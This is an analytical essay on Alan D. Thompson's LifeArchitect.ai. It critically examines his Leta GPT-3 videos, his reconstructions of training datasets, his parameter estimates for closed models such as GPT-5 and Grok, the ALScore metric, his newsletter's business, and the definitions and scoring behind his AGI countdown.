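# Alan D. Thompson's LifeArchitect.ai and its countdown to artificial general intelligence

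## 2020 to 2022: from gifted education to GPT-3

LifeArchitect.ai is the website of Alan D. Thompson, an independent Australian analyst who has followed large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. The site carries the Models Table, a public spreadsheet of more than 800 models, and a similar table of training datasets. It also has papers on the data behind particular models, half-yearly reviews of the field, and a running percentage of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). For this count, AGI means a machine that performs at the level of an average human. In ICMI's *Exploring the Impact of AI with Dr. Alan D Thompson* (2025), an interview with a speakers' bureau, he instead sets the bar at an expert human in practically any field. Thompson also sells a newsletter, *The Memo*.

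### Parameters, tokens and datasets

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It handles text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Thompson estimates 0.7 words per token in *The GPT-3 Leta video series*. The model's parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion, are the adjustable numbers it uses to make predictions. They start as random values. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of real text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

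The training dataset is the text that goes into this process, usually several collections of web pages, books and reference works. The laboratory decides how many times to train on each collection, so a small body of good prose can have more influence than its size suggests. One can measure a dataset in tokens or bytes. A plain English character takes one byte and a token averages about four characters, so English text yields roughly 0.25 tokens per byte, or 250 million per gigabyte. Much of Thompson's work on datasets consists of converting between bytes and tokens.

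### From Mensa to GPT-3

Thompson came to the subject from the study of gifted children. In the interview with ICMI, he recalls programming a chatbot by hand in the early 1990s, combining AI and psychology in a computer science degree, and then leaving the field for a decade to work on human intelligence and high performance. OBM's *Dr Alan D Thompson*, a speaker page on a Northern Territory government events site, places the degree at Edith Cowan University in 2004, but it repeats Thompson's own biography almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation. Both list the doctorate as "from Emerson, 2021", without the institution's full name or a field of study. The only clue to its subject is the book based on the dissertation, *Connected: Intuition and Resonance in Smart People*, which features the parapsychology author Rupert Sheldrake. As far as the biography shows, the doctorate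 concerns intuition, and his computing credential is the bachelor's degree.

For two terms Thompson chaired the gifted families committee of Mensa International, the society for people with high IQs. (The author's note in *What's in my AI?* (Thompson, 2022) shortens this to "chairman for Mensa International", which is a different office.) In May 2020, the month GPT-3 came out, the Journal of Australian Mensa printed his article "The new irrelevance of intelligence". He restated its argument a year later in a press release, *AI fire alarm* (2021). He argued that AI will even out differences in IQ, especially once people connect it to their brains through an interface, and that differences in intelligence would then matter little. According to his biography, the article was polarising and he left Mensa after it appeared.

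### Leta AI

The press release advertised a talk at the 2021 World Gifted Conference co-presented by Leta, an avatar that spoke GPT-3's replies. Thompson named it after Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied exceptionally gifted children. He first typed a conversation with GPT-3 in a text window, then pasted the replies into Synthesia, a commercial service that animates an avatar from a script and took about five minutes to process 30 seconds of speech. Finally, he filmed himself in one take, asking the same questions aloud while the avatar's clips played. Thompson calls his on-camera reactions genuine, though he had already pasted every answer into Synthesia.

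The original GPT-3 only continued text, so it needed a prompt that a clever reply would naturally follow. Through episode 36, the company Quickchat supplied this with its chatbot Emerson, which sent GPT-3 a hidden prompt before each question. From episode 37, Thompson wrote his own prompt, which *Leta AI Series Archive* (Thompson, 2021) reproduces in full. It introduces an uplifting conversation between a human named Alan and an AI named Leta, who is described as "helpful, cheeky, clever, and articulate" and as having the sum of all knowledge. The prompt ends with Alan's name, after which the question is added. GPT-3 then continues the text with a reply that fits the description of Leta. A stop rule ends the output at the next line break, because GPT-3 would otherwise write Alan's part as well.

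In the first episode, according to *Leta transcripts*, Thompson asked Leta who the first woman on the Moon was, and Leta answered Valentina Tereshkova, in 1963. Tereshkova orbited the Earth that year, but no woman had been to the Moon. Thompson said, "Those facts are great," and moved on. He did question another answer, about a director of the conference's host organisation. Leta said "Because I'm a real person!" when he asked later in the episode how it was better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

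A single good reply proves that a model can produce it, and in 2021 most people did not know that models could write such replies. GPT-3 could write a haiku with the right number of syllables, and could infer from the message "Call me. Now." that a brother might have something serious to discuss. The videos don't show how often it does so well, because Thompson re-asked perhaps one question in ten and concedes "a bit of 'cherry picking'". Remarks about Leta's own feelings or brilliance are almost no evidence of either, since the prompt had asked for a brilliant, human-like character. Viewers may also mistake a wrong fact in fluent English for knowledge unless the host happens to check it.

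Thompson drew much larger conclusions in *AI fire alarm*, where he put Leta's full-scale IQ at around 150, in the 99.9th percentile, and declared AI "far more intelligent than any person in the world already". These claims conflict, because one person in a thousand, or some eight million people, scores above the 99.9th percentile. A full-scale IQ also combines a battery of tests, whereas the Leta page refers only to "relevant subtests". The same page tells readers to regard GPT-3 as a very good text predictor and nothing more.

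The Leta series gained viewers slowly. *The sky is on fire* (Thompson, 2021) reports a little over 250,000 YouTube views in December 2021, and *Integrated AI / Index* reports more than a million by April 2022. *Technical highlights* (Thompson, 2025), a two-page sheet for prospective clients, gives a total of five million over 67 episodes. The series ended in July 2023, when OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3. Thompson uploaded the recordings to the Internet Archive, where they are still available.

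### The Integrated AI reports

These conversations are the main evidence in Thompson's June 2021 paper, *Integrated AI: The rising tide lifting all boats*. The paper argues that GPT-3 instantly answers questions that take child prodigies minutes, that its answers are often original, and that brain-machine interfaces will soon give everyone such powers, so that all of humanity could perform at the level of today's rare geniuses. Thompson also asks what education is for, given that memorisation is redundant, and whether learning is necessary at all.

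The paper assumes the interfaces will exist but gives no evidence on when they might arrive or what they could carry. To support the claim of originality, Thompson searched Google for Leta's exact phrases and labelled those without a match "completely new". Among them was a haiku calling procrastination a thief that steals time and opportunities, though English speakers have called procrastination the thief of time since the eighteenth century. An exact search catches copying but misses paraphrase, as Thompson partly noticed when one "unique" definition of intelligence turned out to derive from a psychology textbook. He also describes the conversation that opens the paper as "unprompted", although Emerson's hidden prompt preceded every question.

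*The sky is on fire* was the first in a series of retrospectives, one for 2021 and then two a year, which had reached ten by June 2026. Their thesis hardly changes: AI is already here, it is overwhelmingly beneficial, and most people have not caught up. The first report covers examples such as chip layouts from Google, driverless taxis in Phoenix and GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant built on a version of GPT-3, and dismisses doubters as "Chicken Littles". In one section, which Thompson invites sceptics to skip, he and a friend who practises "angel channeling" give a language model the opening of a message from the angels Gabriel and Michael. The prompt specified the speaker, as it had with Leta, and the model continued the message in the same style. The friend found its guidance deeply applicable to her life.

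The later reports rely more on statistics. The Memo sums up the tenth, *The sky is massive*, with ChatGPT's billion monthly app users and 17 new trillion-parameter models from outside the five biggest laboratories. Thompson first let a model write text for him in *Integrated AI: Endgame* (2023), where it wrote under 5% of the paper. A later retrospective credits Google's Gemini 3 Pro with around 60% of its final text.

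### What's in my AI?

In March 2022 Thompson published *What's in my AI?*, a paper closer to conventional research. It reconstructs the training data of OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3; GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which the open-source group EleutherAI trained on its own dataset, the Pile; Facebook's Megatron-11B and its forerunner RoBERTa; Microsoft and NVIDIA's MT-NLG; and DeepMind's Gopher. The developers had described their data patchily, some in tokens, some in gigabytes, and some without naming the sources. Thompson sorts the data into six groups (Wikipedia, books, journals, pages linked from Reddit, the web archive Common Crawl, and other) and prints what developers disclosed in bold and what he "determined" himself in italics.

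Thompson inferred the italicized figures in several ways. Facebook's researchers gave a combined size of 16 GB for Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels. Thompson subtracted 4.6 GB, the size of a public recreation of BookCorpus, to get 11.4 GB for Wikipedia, and used that figure for GPT-3 as well. For GPT-2, OpenAI had disclosed 40 GB of Reddit-linked pages but no token count, so he took the 19 billion tokens of GPT-3's extended version, assumed that the extension had added about a quarter, and estimated 15 billion. For two of MT-NLG's web collections, he divided the disclosed token counts by 0.25 to get bytes. DeepMind's paper implied both 1 GB and 12.5 GB for Wikipedia, and Thompson used the larger figure because he suspected a misprint. The totals range from 4.6 GB for GPT-1 to 10,550 GB for Gopher.

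GPT-3 was the model most readers cared about. OpenAI's paper gave the number of tokens in each of its five collections, but a size in gigabytes only for Common Crawl. Thompson supplied the other sizes. The last column of the table below shows OpenAI's token counts divided by the tokens per byte that Thompson's own paper lists for the closest part of the Pile.

| Collection | Tokens, disclosed (billions) | Size in the paper (GB) | Tokens per byte | Size at the Pile's ratio (GB) |
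|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 570, disclosed | 0.71 | 1,790 |
| WebText2 (Reddit links) | 19 | 50, inferred | 0.38 | 78 |
| Books1 | 12 | 21, inferred | 0.57 | 45 |
| Books2 | 55 | 101, inferred | 0.54 | 222 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 11.4, inferred | 0.26 | 13 |
| Total | 499 | 753 | | about 2,150 |

Only the Wikipedia row matches the usual ratio of text size to tokens for English. The Common Crawl discrepancy originates in OpenAI's paper, which equates 570 GB with roughly 400 billion tokens. The paper describes the data before filtering as compressed. If the 570 GB is also a compressed size, one would expect a gap of about three times, and the 753 GB total would combine compressed and uncompressed text.

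OpenAI never named the sources of the two book datasets, Books1 and Books2, and in 2021 Thompson had called their origin unclear. Now he suggested that Books1 might be Project Gutenberg, the free library of out-of-copyright books, because he put a cleaned edition of it at 12 billion tokens. But the researchers who made that edition counted about 3 billion words, and elsewhere in the paper Thompson converts words to tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. At that rate Gutenberg has about 4 billion tokens, a third of Books1. His figure of 21 GB is also too high because it adds 3 GB of word counts to 18 GB of text.

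The same mistake affects the Books2 estimate. Thompson suggested that its source was Bibliotik, a file-sharing site for e-books, whose contents EleutherAI had included in the Pile as Books3. He calculates that Books3 has 25 billion tokens, less than half of Books2's 55 billion. He closes the gap by applying Gutenberg's ratio of 0.57 tokens per byte, but that ratio comes from the faulty conversion, so the second match is as unsupported as the first. Thompson does present both matches as possibilities. Other rows contain plainer errors. One converts 107 GB of Megatron's web text into 143 billion tokens, which is impossible because it would mean more tokens than characters. The same figure of 143 appears in MT-NLG's summary, where the detailed table has 228.3. Readers can find these errors because Thompson prints his ratios and assumptions next to the results.

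Later evidence has not overturned OpenAI's token counts, but it has weakened the guess about Books2. *Revealed*, an article on pirated books in AI training, calls OpenAI's 2020 paper the only primary source on the contents of GPT-3's data. It also reports that Shawn Presser, the developer behind Books3, named it in reference to OpenAI's two collections and meant it to give independent developers data of the same quality. Because Books3 was made to imitate Books2, a resemblance between them is weak evidence of where Books2 came from. Authors have since sued OpenAI over Books1 and Books2, alleging piracy, and press coverage of the litigation describes the two as apparently unconnected with Books3. Thompson had ruled out Library Genesis, a far larger pirate library, because it runs to many terabytes, but OpenAI could have taken part of it.

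### The Memo and the site's income

*What's in my AI?* was free, but its successor, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5* (Thompson, 2024), went only to full subscribers of *The Memo*. The newsletter is a digest of AI news with commentary, covering large stories first, then smaller ones, policy, tools to try and personal reflections. Most of each paid edition is behind the paywall. Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *The Memo by LifeArchitect.ai*, dates it to about 2022 and lists 169 issues by mid-2026. Thompson gives the price as US$70 a month.

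Talks and consulting bring in the rest of the income Thompson describes. His highlights sheet lists a 2022 keynote to 4,000 delegates at the software conference Devoxx Belgium and one for Ernst & Young in 2024. His consulting clients include Johnson & Johnson, the engineering firm Mott MacDonald and an unnamed sovereign wealth fund with over $1 trillion; he says confidentiality agreements cover many of the others. Earning his living this way gives Thompson a commercial interest in AI progress looking fast and important, and his newsletter's header displays his own measure of that progress, the AGI percentage.

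The size of the readership is uncertain. Thompson (2026) addresses the 24 May edition of *The Memo* to the US government, Microsoft, Apple and others, plus "10,000+ more recipients", and claims more than 10,000 full subscribers. Thompson (2024) used the same recipients line in *The Memo* two years earlier. The directory Reletter lists "Hundreds of paid subscribers". At the full price, 10,000 subscribers would pay $8.4 million a year, and a few hundred would pay a few hundred thousand dollars. Thompson insists, on the page offering *The Memo* at reduced rates, that everyone on the full list has paid a fee, so free readers cannot explain the difference. PayPal donors may explain part of it, because Thompson assigns their subscriptions by hand and Reletter's count could well leave them out.

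## 2021 to 2026: estimating the size of undisclosed models

Thompson started the Models Table in 2021, and its entries go back to Google's original Transformer of 2017. Each row gives a model's laboratory, total parameters, training tokens, the ratio between the two, main datasets and announcement month, and shows whether the public can use the model. Four columns hold benchmark scores, including GPQA, a set of science questions that a web search won't answer, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Thompson takes a broad view of what counts as a language model and includes DolphinGemma, which Google trained on the sounds of Atlantic spotted dolphins.

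Thompson fills in the rows by hand, usually on launch day, and records some of the compromises in a notes column. For example, GPT-5.1's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, is for the Spanish version. For another model, he had GPT-4o read the GPQA score off a chart. Both notes also appear in *LLM Timeline*, a third-party site that carries his first-person comments. Its newest entries date from February 2026, so it preserves older versions of his figures.

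Developers' own papers supply the sizes of most early models. On a page about his methods, Thompson (2026) writes that around 2023 DeepMind stopped publishing detailed training papers and the leading laboratories began to keep such details confidential. Some disclose very little. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, for example, gives Elon Musk's company xAI a score of zero for explaining how it acquires training data. Other developers, many of them Chinese, still publish their models' weights, so anyone can count the parameters. When a model's size is undisclosed, Thompson enters an estimate in italics. He explains that a displayed 2T (two trillion parameters) means roughly 1T to 3T, or up to 4T with the factor of two that the research group Epoch AI uses.

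The italics disappear when people copy the data. *LLM Timeline* and the plain-text index on Thompson's own page both print his guess for GPT-5 in the same type as sizes that developers disclosed.

A paid edition, *Models Table Pro (Institutional subscription)*, adds grades for Thompson's confidence in each estimate, as well as figures for training compute, cost, energy use and carbon emissions. The public table omits the confidence grades, so its readers can't tell which estimates he is more sure of. The paid edition's licence gives no warranty of accuracy and leaves all risk with the customer.

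### The ALScore

Thompson also rates each model's power with the ALScore, which he calls "quick and dirty". He multiplies a model's parameter count by its training tokens, both in billions, takes the square root and divides by 300. Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2,000 billion tokens. The product is 140,000, its square root is about 374, and the score is about 1.2. In mid-2023, Thompson considered any model that scored at least 1.0 powerful.

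The formula is a reasonably good measure of training effort. Training an ordinary model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so total compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The ALScore is proportional to the square root of this total, so a model trained with four times the compute scores twice as high.

This relationship fails for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token, because the table counts all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its ALScore is about 24, but would be about 4 counting only active parameters. The higher score implies 377 times the training compute of Llama 2, while the active parameters imply about 12 times. Since many of the largest recent models use this design, a ranking by ALScore partly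 reflects how many parameters each model leaves unused per token.

According to *Inside language models (2020–2026 archive)*, Thompson called his size-based "Billboard chart" of models redundant in December 2024 because models could now improve their answers by reasoning for longer, and larger models were no longer necessarily better.

### Five kinds of evidence

Thompson describes five "lenses" for estimating a model's size. One is the price a laboratory charges per token. Models with more active parameters cost more to run, so a high price suggests a large active count. Price is only weak evidence of the total count, which is the number in the public table, and profit margins vary widely between laboratories. Thompson treats price as a secondary input.

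He also looks at benchmark scores, because jumps in scores between generations have usually come with more parameters and training compute. But scores follow size only loosely, as a comparison on the same page shows. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025 with 20.9 billion parameters, scores 71.5 on GPQA, while GPT-4o, released in May 2024 with an estimated 200 billion, scores 53.6. Training methods improved enough in those fifteen months for a model about a tenth of the size to score higher.

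Hardware limits how large an undisclosed model can be. The number of chips in a data centre caps the compute available for training, although a laboratory can use the same compute to train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. The hardware that runs a finished model limits its size more directly. Thompson estimated that Mistral Medium 3 had 50 billion parameters because Mistral had said that customers could host it on four graphics processors. Four 80-gigabyte processors could hold 160 billion parameters at two bytes each, so Mistral's statement rules out a giant model but is consistent with many sizes other than 50 billion.

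Thompson checks his estimates for closed models against models with published weights, whose exact sizes are known. This helps only if the closed laboratories build in similar ways, and the open models themselves vary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 60% larger than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but it scores 90.1 on GPQA and Kimi scores 90.5.

The last lens combines news reports, rumours and private information. Thompson has "private channels with several labs", and what he hears through them sometimes directly determines an entry. Of the five lenses, only this one could supply the exact size of a closed model, but it is also the only one readers can't check, and he doesn't mark which public entries depend on it. Several analysts may also be repeating the same rumour, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

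Errors in estimated size affect the rest of the table. Thompson first estimates a model's training tokens by multiplying its parameter count by a typical ratio, then adjusts the result using what the laboratory has said about compute and data. The ratios he has recorded run from 1.7 tokens per parameter in 2020 to 80,000 for a small model in 2026. At a fixed ratio, doubling the parameters also doubles the tokens and quadruples the implied compute, so the 1T to 4T band around a displayed 2T becomes a sixteenfold range of compute. The paid edition's cost and energy figures depend on compute.

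### Grok

Thompson's main evidence for his method is xAI's Grok series. On 15 November 2025, Musk told an interviewer that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion parameters and that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. According to the methodology page, Thompson had listed Grok-3 at 3 trillion since February and Grok-4 at 3 trillion since July.

On 9 July 2025, the day Grok 4 launched, Thompson (2025) gave a different estimate of "around 5T parameters trained on 80T tokens" in his newsletter *Special edition*. He called this his centre point, based on his GPT-5 and Grok papers. He may have entered 3T in the table that day, or revised the figure later in July. According to the methodology page, the figure is 3T because xAI had improved an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Thompson also noted in the newsletter that xAI had put its extra compute into reinforcement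 learning (training by trial and error) and not into a much larger initial training run, yet he still estimated 5T. An estimate of 5T for a 3T model is inexact but decent, since it falls within the stated error band.

The Grok-3 figure is harder to check because Thompson (2025) reserved the size estimate in *What's in Grok?* for subscribers. The Memo's release note, also titled *What's in Grok?* (2025), confirms that the report covered Grok-4 and Grok-5 too, but gives no sizes. One public excerpt from the report estimates that Grok-3, stored at four bits per parameter, would fit "easily" on a single NVIDIA DGX B200 server or several H100 chips. At four bits, 3 trillion parameters take up 1,500 gigabytes, which is more than the server's 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory and would require 19 H100s. Thompson either assumed a smaller model or did not do this multiplication. *LLM Timeline* lists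 Grok-3 at 3T, but that copy was made after Musk's interview.

Two other Grok estimates changed considerably. In August 2024, Thompson's *Grok* page put Grok-2 at about 600 billion parameters, but the June 2026 table lists 400 billion. The February 2026 copy lists Grok 4.2 at 3 trillion, with the note "No details provided", probably because Thompson carried the figure over from Grok 4. A MindStudio company blog post on xAI's roadmap puts Grok 4.2 at 500 billion, and ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI* reports that Musk gave the same size for its successor, Grok 4.3. By June the table listed 500 billion for both. If that is right, the original estimate for Grok 4.2 was six times the actual size, far outside the error band. The methodology page, last updated that month, includes the two matches but omits this miss.

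### GPT-4 and GPT-5

Thompson used a figure of 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4 in calculations in May 2024, and the table had the same number two years later. OpenAI has never confirmed it. Thompson connects it with widely reported figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A 2024 NVIDIA chart that labels a model "GPT-4 1.8T MoE" also gives it some support, since NVIDIA supplies OpenAI's chips.

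Thompson's estimate for GPT-5 has changed much more. His page on the model, *GPT 5*, lists the clues he collected before its release. In May 2024, Microsoft compared GPT-3 to a shark, GPT-4 to an orca and the next model to a whale. Thompson scaled the parameters by the animals' body weights and got 52.5 trillion, though he advised against reading much into the comparison. In October, OpenAI's finance chief called the next model "an order of magnitude bigger". Thompson converted this to 17.6 trillion parameters for a mixture of experts, or around 3.5 trillion for a model that uses all its parameters.

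In August 2024, Thompson published *What's in GPT-5?*, a 27-page report on the model's training data that he drafted in a single night. He used OpenAI's known partnerships to identify more than 27 likely datasets, from sources including YouTube, News Corp and the Icelandic government. He estimated that they contained about half a quadrillion tokens before filtering and more than 70 trillion after. A partnership shows that OpenAI could have used a source, but not how much of it went into training.

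The report lists synthetic data, which is text written by another model, first among its sources. It was the largest source and may have had the weakest evidence. A month before the report, Thompson had logged a post by a developer known as Teknium, who wrote that OpenAI was using more than 50 trillion synthetic tokens for GPT-5 and that the source was not public. If Thompson relied on this post, most of his estimate of 70 trillion tokens is based on one claim with no public source.

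The report's parameter estimate is behind the paywall, but Thompson hinted that it was high. Later in August, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that a meaningfully better model would have to be at least 20 times bigger, and Thompson noted that this agreed with his own estimates. Twenty times the size of GPT-4 would be 35 trillion parameters. Parakhin may have meant compute, though, since he then discussed the size of the data centre.

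After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Thompson's page estimated that it had about 300 billion parameters and 114 trillion tokens. The February 2026 copy of the table lists 1.7 trillion parameters. The page later widened its estimate to a range of 300 billion to 3 trillion, which gives an ALScore of about 19 to 62 with 114 trillion tokens. The June table lists 3 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the size, so these estimates cannot be checked, but a tenfold change after release is much larger than the uncertainty Thompson attaches to any single estimate.

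### Li's knowledge probes

In April 2026 Bojie Li of Pine AI published *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates the size of closed models in a different way, based on the idea that larger models can store more facts. Li tested 89 models of known size on factual recall, fitted the relationship between accuracy and size, and used it to infer the size of closed models from their accuracy. The fit is good (R² = 0.917), but in the results that Thompson reproduces, the 90% intervals for individual models still run from about a third of the estimate to three times it.

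Thompson compares his figures with Li's for four models and finds that they largely agree. For two of them, Grok-3 and Grok-4, he uses the disclosed size, so those comparisons test only Li's method. For GPT-5, Thompson has 3T and Li about 4.1T, but Thompson's figure was still 1.7T in February, before Li's paper. Claude Opus 4.6 is the only model for which Li's estimate, about 5.3T, is close to one that Thompson had already made, which was 5T in the February copy.

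The full lists agree less well. Of the 22 models on both lists, seven have estimates in the June 2026 table that fall outside Li's 90% intervals. If the table were correct and Li's intervals well calibrated, about two should fall outside.

| Model | Models Table, June 2026 | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70B | 630B | 211B–1.9T |
| GPT-4o | 200B | 720B | 241B–2.1T |
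| o1 | 200B | 3.5T | 1.2T–10.3T |
| GPT-4.1 | 300B | 2.2T | 719B–6.4T |
| o3 | 600B | 3.0T | 1.0T–8.9T |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0T | 9.7T | 3.2T–28.7T |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.0T | 1.4T | 478B–4.2T |

Six of the seven are OpenAI models, and Thompson's figure is lower for all six. That looks more like a systematic difference than random error.

Li's figures are questionable as parameter counts. Musk said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 share a 3T base, yet Li estimates 2.1T for one and 3.2T for the other. His intervals include 3T both times, but the gap between his estimates must come from something other than size, such as later training. The estimates are also sensitive to accuracy, doubling with every 4.4 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, so Li estimates that it is almost five times larger. If reasoning helps a model recall facts, o1 could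 score higher without having more parameters.

None of this shows that Thompson's lower figures are correct. For o1, he reports that Ege Erdil of Epoch AI also estimated about 200 billion parameters, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Even 400 billion would be only a third of Li's lower limit. Erdil's estimate is also a rough inference, and OpenAI has not published o1's actual size.

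Thompson's explanation is that Li measures "effective knowledge capacity", which can differ from the raw parameter count. That is plausible, but he applies it unevenly. He treats agreement with Li as a reason for more confidence in an estimate, and a gap as a sign that the two methods measure different things, so the comparison can never count against his estimates. He also names o1 as a case where Li's figure is lower than the usual estimates, although Li's figure is 17 times Thompson's own.

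Some of the agreement may not be independent either. Between February and June, Thompson raised his estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 400 billion parameters, which is below Li's interval, to 1 trillion, which is inside it. He also raised Claude Opus 4.1 from 2 trillion to 5 trillion, which is further from Li's 3.2 trillion, so he was not simply copying Li. But any estimate he adjusted in light of Li's results can't count as separate confirmation of them.

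### Who uses the figures

On the *Models Table* page, Alan Thompson describes the table as "trusted by" MIT, Harvard, Apple and Microsoft, and cites one research paper for each. In the MIT paper, Mertens and N. Thompson (not Alan) examine whether leading developers owe their success to a "secret sauce". The Harvard paper is about how language models' capabilities change with scale. Alan Thompson's footnotes identify the papers but not which of his figures they used, so the citations don't necessarily show trust in his estimates. A researcher can use the table as an index of release dates and disclosed sizes without relying on the estimates.

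Apple and Microsoft seem to have used Thompson's work more specifically. His *Grok* page describes him as Apple's "primary source for model sizes" in a September 2024 paper, apparently *UI-JEPA*, on using people's on-screen activity to infer what they want. In January 2025, The Memo told subscribers that papers from Microsoft and Apple had used his analyses as "the basis for model details".

The Microsoft paper he lists is *MEDEC*, a benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes. It became known outside medicine because it included parameter counts for closed models, which the press reported as a leak. Microsoft is OpenAI's close partner, so readers could assume that its researchers had inside knowledge. If Thompson's account is right, at least some of these figures were his own public estimates, so their appearance in *MEDEC* is not evidence that he was correct.

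Thompson also reports that a 2024 G7 document on AI cited *What's in GPT-5?*. He lists the heads of government who received the document, including Joe Biden and Giorgia Meloni, but doesn't say what it cited the report for. In a banner on the site's *Inside language models* page, he makes the broader claim that his work "guides official AI policy for Microsoft, Harvard, MIT, UN, G7". The papers he lists are research publications, and being cited in them doesn't show that his work guides policy.

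## 2017 to 2024: the countdown's definition and its rise to 88%

The percentage at the top of *The Memo* comes from *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running list of AI news in which Thompson dates each entry and explains why it matters. Each entry gives a new or unchanged percentage unless it is marked INFO. The list starts with the pioneers of computing, whose work takes the countdown from 0 to 10%. The countdown reached 88% in December 2024.

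### Three definitions of AGI

Thompson's main standard for AGI is the average human, by which he means the median. He also gives a definition he calls slightly stricter, which requires a machine to understand the world at least as well as "any human, in practically every field" and to act on it through a body. His short version is a machine at least as good as a human "in every aspect".

A machine could meet the first definition and fail the second, because about half of all people are better than the median person at any given task. Read literally, the second is even more demanding than Thompson's definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is the level of an expert human in practically any field. The second, shorter definition omits "practically", so a single weak ability would disqualify a machine that was superhuman at everything else.

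In practice, Thompson mostly measures AGI against the median human and also requires it to have a body. He describes this median human as a 30-year-old woman from India who speaks two languages, has an IQ of 100 and can hold about seven items in working memory. She can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, but can't build a house. Parts of the profile fit an American professional better than the world median. The first job he lists for her is product manager, and her score of 1050 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, is average only among people who take it.

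By Thompson's own account, machines passed this standard long ago if its physical requirements are left out. He wrote in *Executive Summary* (2023) that AI models had outperformed the average human since 2020. In October 2023, he announced in a press release, *Artificial general intelligence is here*, that current models already exceeded that level. The countdown stood at 55 or 56% that month. The announcement and the countdown can both be right only if the missing points were for things those models couldn't do, such as physical work.

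### Why Thompson requires a body

A reader objected that putting GPT-4 in a robot would make it more useful but no smarter, just as curing Stephen Hawking's paralysis would not have made him smarter.

Thompson replies that intelligence may include the ability to deal with new or trying situations, and asks how a machine without a body could deal with a physical one. He also points out that Hawking had full use of his body for more than two decades before his illness took hold, and questions whether Hawking could have made his discoveries without ever having fallen over or moved a pen. He notes that the major IQ tests for children require them to handle blocks, cards and other objects.

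None of these replies shows that a robot body would make GPT-4 more intelligent. The point about Hawking's early life is the most interesting, but it concerns how a mind develops. Thompson defines AGI by performance, so a model that learned physics entirely from text should count as much as one that learned it from physical experience. The blocks in children's IQ tests largely test spatial reasoning. And Hawking could have dealt with many physical emergencies by telling other people what to do.

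A simpler argument for requiring embodiment is that most people do physical tasks every day, so a machine that can't do them doesn't match the average person's performance, however intelligent it is. Thompson acknowledges that other approaches to AGI leave embodiment out. Including it is a reasonable choice of definition if he applies it consistently. He takes the requirement quite far, as his list of human abilities also includes touch, taste, smell and proprioception (the sense of where one's body parts are).

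### How Thompson sets the number

Thompson publishes no weights for these abilities and no formula for turning evidence into points. In the 19 May 2023 edition of *The Memo*, he wrote that TidyBot, a household robot that uses a language model to decide where things belong, "nudged me to up my AGI progress from 48% to 49%".

Similar achievements can therefore earn very different numbers of points. In December 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra became the first language model to reach 90% on MMLU, just above the expert score, and Thompson added five points. In June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the first to beat specialists with PhDs on GPQA, and he added one. Thompson also credited Gemini's ability to handle images, audio and video, but didn't separate the points for that from the points for MMLU. Some scored entries don't concern AI capabilities. One from April 2024, which left the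 countdown at 72%, is Thompson's own Declaration on AI Consciousness.

How far Thompson raises the countdown seems to depend partly on how much the news surprises him. He writes test prompts, called ALPrompts, designed to be especially hard for leading models. No model had scored more than two out of five on the latest version, and he hadn't expected one to solve it for a long time. When OpenAI's o1 got full marks in September 2024, he wrote that he would re-evaluate his life's work, and he added five percentage points to the countdown.

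People with different expectations would have chosen different numbers. Thompson gave eight points to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play Atari games, chat, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* thought Gato was about what they would have expected from past progress, and might have given it one point or none.

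Thompson has also changed entries after publishing them. The May 2024 entry for GPT-4o raises the countdown from 73 to 74%. In a note marked "Amended", Thompson justifies this as "a minor update" because of the model's new functions and its score on MMMU, a test with images. The note replaced his original ruling, which was probably that GPT-4o merited no increase. He headed the 11 June newsletter "AGI: 74%", so he had added the point within a month of the model's release.

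Thompson did not label some other edits. The November 2026 copy contains a December 2024 entry for an electronic smell sensor that was not on the list in March 2025. He has since removed a November 2023 entry that dismissed a rumour about Q*, a supposed AGI breakthrough at OpenAI. Neither edit changes a percentage, but they show that the list is not a fixed record of what he thought at the time.

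The listed dates also don't always match when Thompson changed the percentage. He now lists AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind geometry system released in mid-January 2024, at 65%, but he still gave 64% in his newsletter of 31 January. Either the newsletter's header was out of date, or he added the point later and dated it to the month of the release.

### When the countdown began

Thompson's suggested citation dates the countdown to 2020–2026. The earliest firm evidence of it is from March 2023, when Thompson linked to it in his summary and mentioned a video, filmed that month, that showed 42%. The page is probably about a year older. Its internal number on the website is 2000, and his June 2022 report, *The sky is bigger than we imagine* (Thompson, 2022), is number 2090. If the numbers follow the order of creation, the page came before the report, although he could have filled it in later.

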